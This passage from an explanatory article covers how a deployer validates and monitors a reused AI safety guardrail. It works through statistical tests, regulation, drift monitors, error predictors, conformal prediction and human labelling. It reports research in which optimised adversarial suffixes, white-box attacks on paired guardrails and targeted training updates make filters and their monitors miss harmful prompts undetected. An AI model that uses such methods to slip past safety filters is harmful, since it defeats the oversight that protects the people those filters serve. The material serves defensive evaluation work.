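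The final test needs fresh messages even if the hospital only compares existing filters. Suppose that ten filters each have a true false-positive rate of 1% and make errors independently. The chance that at least one of them flags none of 300 harmless messages is about 40%. If the hospital chose that filter because of this result, it could not use the same result to claim 95% confidence that the filter's rate was below 1%. A new sample used only to test the chosen filter avoids this problem.

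### Who is responsible under current rules

No standard for reusing guardrails seems to have as much force as ISO 26262 has for car manufacturers. ISO 26262 isn't a legal condition for approving a vehicle. But according to ZVEI, most supply contracts require it, and under German law a manufacturer may have to pay damages if it can't prove it used state-of-the-art methods.

The EU AI Act doesn't mention guardrails by name. Its closest provisions apply to "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes some uses in hiring, education, medical devices and other areas. Under Article 25, the provider of such a system and the supplier of a component must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. So a developer who downloads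 an openly licensed guard model may have no such agreement with its supplier.

Under Article 25, a company also takes on the provider's duties, including those on accuracy and robustness, if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if it wasn't planned for in the original assessment and either affects compliance or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. Replacing a guardrail could meet this definition, but doesn't always. The hospital would have these duties only if its assistant were high-risk and the hospital had made one of these changes.

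These provisions do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products regulated by other EU safety laws.

In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises organisations to measure an AI system's performance under conditions similar to those of its deployment, and to document how far the results generalise beyond the conditions in which the system was developed. This advice fits the hospital's problem well, but it concerns AI systems in general. In its 2024 guidance for generative AI, NIST recommends content filters but does not set sample sizes or error limits for reusing one.

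The UK's Online Safety Act has more specific rules on automated detection, but they cover online platforms and search services, not a hospital's internal assistant. A schedule to the Act, *Codes of practice under section 41*, requires the regulator Ofcom to consider how accurate, effective and unbiased a detection technology is before recommending it in a code of practice.

In 2025, Ofcom proposed that some larger platforms assess whether suitable technology exists to detect fraud, grooming and certain other illegal content, and review the tools they already used. Under the draft criteria, described in Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom’s Proactive Technology Measures* (2025), a platform would have to evaluate the technology with "appropriate" metrics, find an "appropriate balance" between precision and detection, and have people review an "appropriate proportion" of what it detected. In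 choosing the balance, the platform would have to consider how common the illegal content was on its own service and what share of the detected content was harmless.

A platform could hardly meet these criteria with only a vendor's test results, because both the prevalence and the share of wrong flags depend on its own traffic. But the draft contained no numerical limits. In the same article, the lawyer Graham Smith objects that two similar platforms could accept very different numbers of wrong removals, so users couldn't predict how the rules would affect them. Ofcom acknowledged that the effects on free expression could vary significantly between services. A single limit for all services would be hard to justify because the harms and their prevalence differ, but without any limit it is difficult to tell whether a filter has failed its test.

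Ofcom's later decisions rely less on platforms' own judgement. Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026), published in November, recommends that certain services use technology to detect previously unidentified child sexual abuse images. Ofcom plans to consult next spring on detecting a broader range of harms. The Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* reports that Ofcom is considering directing some services to use specific technologies it believes are effective, and that the new duties should take effect from early 2027 if Parliament approves them.

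Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) is part of a statement advising the government on minimum accuracy standards for tools that detect terrorism and child sexual abuse content. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom favoured accreditation based on audits and rejected mandatory independent testing. A platform that installed an accredited tool would still need to measure the tool's error rates on its own traffic, particularly if its users wrote in languages or formats that the developer hadn't tested.

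## Watching a guardrail in use without labels

Suppose the hospital's filter passes its final test in March, and by June pharmacists are using the assistant for new kinds of work. The filter still scores every message, but the messages arrive without labels. Leong (2026) points out in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that a classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 80% produces no error signal until someone labels its inputs. Pharmacists may complain about blocked questions, but someone who received help with stealing opioids has no reason to report it.

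Researchers have tried to detect such losses by comparing new scores with old ones, re-scoring stored prompts, training a second model to predict the guardrail's errors, and adjusting the guardrail's confidence to the new traffic. As explained earlier, any such method works only if its assumption about what has changed is correct.

### Comparing recent scores with old ones

A score monitor compares the scores of the latest *w* messages with a frozen sample of earlier scores. For any score *s*, let *F*ref(*s*) be the share of the earlier scores at or below *s*, and *F*new(*s*) the same share among the latest messages. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the two:

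*D* = maxₛ | *F*new(*s*) − *F*ref(*s*) |

If 95% of the earlier scores are at or below 0.1, but only 70% of the latest 100 are, *D* is at least 0.25. With each new message, the oldest one leaves the window and the monitor calculates *D* again. It makes so many comparisons that *D* will sometimes be large by chance. Leong therefore set the alarm level by running the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recording the largest *D* in each, and taking the 97th percentile of those values.

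Leong tested the monitor on four guardrails. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind. A run counted as a success if the alarm came after the change and the monitor raised no alarm on a matching stream without a change. The monitor succeeded in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%). With a window of 100, the alarm came an average of about 40 prompts after the change. The other 106 runs failed because of false alarms, either before the change or on the matching stream.

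The average delay, in messages, depended on both the guardrail and the new prompts:

| Guardrail | Paraphrased harmful prompts | Prompts in Singlish | Public jailbreaks | Adversarial suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 28 | 32 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 28 | 28 |

An alarm means only that the guardrail's scores have changed, so these results don't measure how well the monitor detects lost accuracy. The new prompts were mostly harmful and the earlier ones harmless, so a guardrail that correctly gave the new prompts high scores would also have triggered the alarm. In another condition, Leong hid harmful passages in long texts, but the software cut every text to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in two thirds of the examples. The monitor still detected the change, after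 25 to 47 messages on average.

The opposite failure, missing a real change, is more dangerous. Leong used 22 harmful prompts with suffixes that an algorithm had optimised to make DeBERTa score them as safe. The monitor on DeBERTa's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs, because successful attacks receive the same low scores as harmless messages. The runs reused the same 22 prompts, so the exact rate means little, but any monitor that reads only the scores of the guardrail under attack has the same weakness.

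A second guardrail can help detect this kind of attack. Leong compared DeBERTa's scores with Llama Guard 3's on 49 attacked prompts that DeBERTa scored as safe, and raised an alarm when the two disagreed by more than they did on 95% of unattacked inputs. This caught 37 of the 49. Using Text-Moderation as the second guardrail caught 46, even though it has the same architecture as DeBERTa. However, this method can't detect an error that both guardrails make. In a separate test, an attacker with access to the weights of two related guardrails got both to score 11 of 20 prompts as safe, although some of those prompts had received low scores before the attack.

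Ordinary variety in the traffic also causes false alarms. Leong set the monitor's alarm level on uniform prompts, then ran it on a harmless mixture that included code, fiction and long conversations. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the level on a sample of the mixture reduced it to 2.6%. Leong tested this only on DeBERTa, but the result is a good reason for the hospital to build its reference from pharmacists' messages. The reference would have to cover night shifts and flu season as well as quiet weeks. It would also include any mistakes the filter was already making, so the monitor would treat those as normal.

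Small changes are hard to detect in a short window. In a simulation with artificial scores, the KS monitor became reliable only when the new messages made up 20% of the traffic. When they made up 4%, CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, detected the change after about 930 messages. CUSUM's false-alarm rate on mixed traffic is unclear because it stayed near 6% in one run and rose to 100% in another. If harmful messages at the hospital rose twentyfold, from 0.1% to 2%, their share would still be below the lowest that Leong tested.

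### Estimating the false-positive rate from stored prompts

After an update to the backbone of an activation probe, a deployer can avoid the ambiguity of changing traffic by scoring the same harmless prompts again. Shire and Kim use the prompts that originally set the threshold *T*. They calculate the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ of the old scores, and μ₁ and σ₁ for the new ones. Assuming that the scores are normally distributed, they then estimate how much the false-positive rate has changed:

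estimated ratio = [1 − Φ((*T* − μ₁) / σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((*T* − μ₀) / σ₀)]

where Φ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The check raises an alarm if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the earlier example, where a rise of 0.5 in the scores took the false-positive rate from 1% to 3.4%, the ratio is 3.4 and the check raises an alarm.

Shire and Kim tested the check on 156 cases, each consisting of one layer of a model before and after an update. They counted a case as damaged if the false-positive rate on other harmless prompts had at least doubled or at least halved. They compared the check with three alternatives:

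| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| KS test on the stored prompts' scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Rule based on AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |

The KS test flagged almost half of the undamaged cases because it reacts to any change in the scores, including changes far below the threshold. The AUROC rule missed nearly all the damage because the updates hardly affected the ranking. A direct count did about as well as the estimate and is simpler, so most deployers could use the count instead.

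The estimated-rate check did worse than its averages on some model updates. For the update from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B to the instruct version, the check typically caught only about one of three damaged layers. For the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, it flagged two of the three undamaged layers.

Re-scoring stored prompts also has a much narrower purpose than a score monitor. It can't detect a shift in the traffic, because the stored prompts stay the same when pharmacists start asking new questions. For a guardrail that reads text, it is useful only when the guardrail itself may have changed, for example after a provider upgrades a hosted service.

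Harmless prompts also can't be used to measure how many harmful ones the guardrail misses. Shire and Kim trained updates to make a probe miss a specific type of harm. For one type, three of five attempts reduced detection by at least 10 percentage points without triggering either the estimated-rate check or the AUROC rule, and the loss was visible only on their labelled harmful prompts.

### Predicting which verdicts are wrong

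A third approach trains a second model to estimate the probability that each of the guardrail's verdicts is correct. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman developed such a method at Microsoft (*CorrectGuard*, 2026) for services whose privacy rules prevent staff from reading users' messages. They run the guardrail on public datasets with known labels and record whether each verdict was right. They train the second model on these records, then give it a user's message and the guardrail's verdict to assess.

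They tried several designs:

- GPT-5.4, a general language model, with instructions and ten labelled examples in its prompt;
- language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned to judge verdicts;
- a small network that reads an embedding, which is a list of numbers representing the message's meaning;
- the same network reading only a noisy string of bits derived from the embedding, for services where even another model may not read the message.

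Faulkner and colleagues tested these with leave-one-dataset-out tests on 13 datasets. They measured how much more accurate each predictor was than simply trusting every verdict. The table gives the best result for each design, in percentage points:

| Guardrail | Its own accuracy | Gain, GPT-5.4 | Gain, fine-tuned model | Gain, embedding | Gain, noisy bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 25.8 | 14.8 | 14.4 | 0.9 |
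| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 11.2 | 8.2 | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 69% | 13.6 | 6.8 | 1.2 | 3.1 |

The weakest guardrail benefited most, probably in part because judging a yes-or-no verdict amounts to classifying the message again. GPT-5.4's gains may therefore come largely from its being a better classifier than the guardrails. The gains also varied between datasets. With Qwen3Guard, the best GPT-5.4 version improved on the guardrail's own accuracy in only 6 of the 13 datasets.

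Even the two stronger guardrails were wrong on almost a third of these items, so a predictor had many errors to find. A guardrail that is rarely wrong is much harder to improve this way. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the averages imply that the best predictor flagged roughly 62% of the wrong verdicts and 10% of the right ones. With 31% of verdicts wrong, about 74% of its flags are correct. If only 1% of verdicts were wrong and those two rates stayed the same, about 6% of its flags would be correct. Most would be false alarms, as happens with a guardrail when harmful content is rare.

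The predictors' probabilities were unreliable on unfamiliar datasets. Among the predictors that gave probabilities, the lowest calibration error was about 21 percentage points, so the hospital couldn't average them to estimate its filter's accuracy. The predictors were better at ranking verdicts from most to least trustworthy, which would let a service accept the most trustworthy verdicts automatically and send the rest for a second check. But to keep the error rate among accepted verdicts at 10% or below, a service using the best predictors could accept only 24% to 36% of all verdicts.

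*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) predicts a guard model's errors from its internal states. The method uses separate logistic regressions for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, because errors in the first are missed harms and errors in the second are false positives. It reverses a verdict when the estimated probability of error is above one half. Separate regressions gave more accurate corrections than a single shared one in all 60 comparisons.

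To create labels, Sandoval and Topcu had a language model, GPT-5-Nano, apply a written policy. The table shows how often each guard model agreed with those labels before and after correction, and what share of the harmful items it had missed the correction caught:

| Guard model | Agreement, PKU-SafeRLHF | Missed harm caught | Agreement, WildGuardMix | Missed harm caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81% | 89.8% → 93.3% | 55% |
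| Llama Guard 3 | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70% | 92.3% → 94.3% | 35% |
| WildGuard | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38% | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29% |

Stronger guard models again gained less. These tests were also easier than CorrectGuard's, because the training and test items came from the same dataset.

The corrections also move the guard model towards the labels the predictor was trained on. When Sandoval and Topcu scored WildGuard against human labels on WildGuardMix, correction reduced its accuracy from 98.7% to 95.7%. WildGuard had trained on part of this data, so the 98.7% may be too high. Even so, a deployer who trusted the error predictor would have recorded an improvement while the guard's agreement with the human labels fell.

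The same predictor can also monitor a guardrail in use. If it is well calibrated, its average estimated error equals the true error rate, so 1,000 verdicts with an average estimated error of 3% should include about 30 mistakes. Because a shift in the traffic can destroy this calibration, Sandoval and Topcu use the estimates as a warning signal. They count the verdicts with a low estimated chance of being correct and raise an alarm when these become more frequent than in a reference period.

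To test this, they mixed items from ten attack categories absent from the predictor's training data into traffic checked by Llama Guard 3. The share of attack items rose slowly from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the share had reached 11.5%. By then, about 420 items from the new category would have arrived. It also raised false alarms on 14 of 90 clean streams.

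A KS monitor on Llama Guard's ordinary scores also detected all 100 attacks. It was slightly slower, with a typical share of 13.4%, but raised no false alarms on the clean streams. The error predictor therefore had no clear advantage as an alarm, though a deployer can also use it to correct verdicts. A third method, which treats the share of low-confidence verdicts as an estimate of the error rate, raised a false alarm on every clean stream. That share was 6.1% when Sandoval and Topcu set the alarm level and 7.3% on the clean test traffic, and this small difference was enough to trigger the alarms.

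### Conformal prediction and importance weighting

Unlike the other methods, conformal prediction comes with a mathematical guarantee. It gives a set of possible labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If the set contains only "safe" or only "harmful", the application acts on that label. If it contains both or neither, the application can send the message to a person.

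The deployer starts with labelled messages and calculates a nonconformity score for each, which is 1 minus the probability that the guardrail gave the correct label. With 99 messages and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th-lowest score. For a new message, the prediction set includes every label whose score is at or below the cut-off. The correct label's score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100 when ranked with the 99 earlier scores, so the set includes the correct label at least 90% of the time. This works even if the guardrail is inaccurate, but its sets will then often contain both labels.

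The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new messages is equally likely. If the 99 messages came from chatbot users and the new one comes from a pharmacist, the argument about ranks no longer holds.

Like the earlier bound on overall error, the guarantee is an average over all messages. When harm is rare, the guarantee can hold even if the sets are wrong for every harmful message. The hospital could avoid this by calibrating separately on harmful messages, but it would need labelled harmful messages that resemble future ones.

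Importance weighting tries to repair the guarantee after covariate shift. Each old message gets a weight equal to how much more common that kind of message has become:

*w*(*x*) = *P*new(*x*) / *P*old(*x*)

If dose questions rise from 1% to 60% of the traffic, as in the earlier example, each old dose question gets a weight of 60, and each of the other old messages gets a weight of about 0.4. The deployer uses these weights to set the conformal cut-off, instead of counting all the old messages equally.

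Even with exactly correct weights, a few old messages may determine the result. The effective sample size measures this:

effective sample size = (Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*²

If 300 labelled chatbot messages include three questions about doses, the weights above make them worth only about eight equally weighted messages.

A common way to estimate the weights is to train a classifier to tell old messages from new ones. If both samples are the same size and the classifier gives a message odds of 3 to 1 of being new, that message's weight is 3. Leong trained a logistic regression on each guardrail's internal representations, which contained between 768 and 4,096 numbers per message, and limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10.

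For Text-Moderation, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, the classifier separated the old and new messages perfectly. It gave each of the 300 old messages such a high probability of being old that they all received the minimum weight of 0.1. Because the weights were equal, the weighted cut-off was almost the same as the ordinary one. The software gave no warning. The effective sample size was 300, the highest possible value, which here indicated that the weighting had failed.

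On public jailbreaks, the share of Llama Guard 3's sets containing the correct label had fallen from 89% to about 54%, and weighting added only two points. DeBERTa was the only guardrail that avoided the collapse. On paraphrased prompts, weighting raised DeBERTa's share from about 40% to 79%, still short of the 90% target.

A classifier can separate almost any two groups of messages when it has thousands of numbers per message and only a few hundred messages. Leong showed this by randomly splitting harmless messages into two groups and training a classifier to tell them apart. Using Text-Moderation's representations, the classifier was 94% accurate on its training messages but no better than chance on others. When Leong compressed the representations to 32 numbers before estimating the weights for the jailbreak test, the share of sets with the correct label rose to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3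 and 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, both shares fell sharply.

These recoveries are encouraging but hard to interpret. Llama Guard's effective sample size after compression was about 20. Leong didn't measure how many sets contained both labels, which guarantees that a set includes the correct one. The test also broke the weights' assumption that only the mix of messages changes, because all the labelled messages were harmless and all the new ones were harmful. A deployer can at least check the effective sample size and distrust the result if that size is very small, or if it is close to the full sample size even though the traffic has clearly changed.

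### What human labels add

When a monitor raises an alarm, someone has to read messages to find out why. Suppose the hospital's filter normally flags 20 messages a day and suddenly flags 40. If the extra flags are attempts to obtain opioids, the filter is working, and the rise in attempts is a separate problem for the hospital. If they are questions about a new cancer drug, the hospital should reset the threshold or retrain the filter. The scores could look the same in both cases, so they may not be enough to tell which has happened. Sangfor has a person confirm each new threat before it updates its guardrail.

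Unlike the monitors, labels can also reveal violations of a new rule. If the hospital's safety committee bars the assistant from recommending doses for newborns, staff who label replies under the new rule will catch the first such recommendation they read. They may also find that the rule is unclear, which an error predictor trained on old labels couldn't detect.

Tracking false positives this way takes little work. With 2,000 messages a day, staff could read all of the roughly 20 flagged messages and would notice within days if the false-positive rate doubled. Missed harm takes much longer to measure. If staff read 50 randomly chosen unflagged messages a day and found no harmful ones in a month, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.2% of unflagged messages were harmful. That could still mean four missed messages a day, when the hospital expects only two harmful messages a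 day in total. The hospital would therefore need to read more of the messages with high scores, as in its pilot, and regularly test the filter with known harmful messages.

Sandoval and Topcu tested how much new labels help after an alarm. For each of 100 simulated attacks, they used 300 new labels to update the error predictor and 300 more to test it, and collected further labels if the first update failed. An update passed if, compared with before the attack, detection had fallen by no more than 5 percentage points and the false-positive rate had risen by no more than 5. An update passed in 79 cases, 64 of them on the first attempt. Detection improved in only 44 of the 79, and the median improvement was 1.4 points. In many of the other 35, the labels mainly confirmed that the system was still good enough. GPT-5-Nano supplied the labels, so human labels might give different results.

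Labelling messages only after an alarm leaves no labels for periods without one. In another experiment, Sandoval and Topcu ran several attacks in succession and added each one to the monitor's reference traffic after a successful update. Two of the five sequences ended with an attack that caused no alarm, so there were no labels to confirm whether those attacks had been harmless. A hospital that labels some randomly chosen messages every week would also have evidence about periods without alarms.
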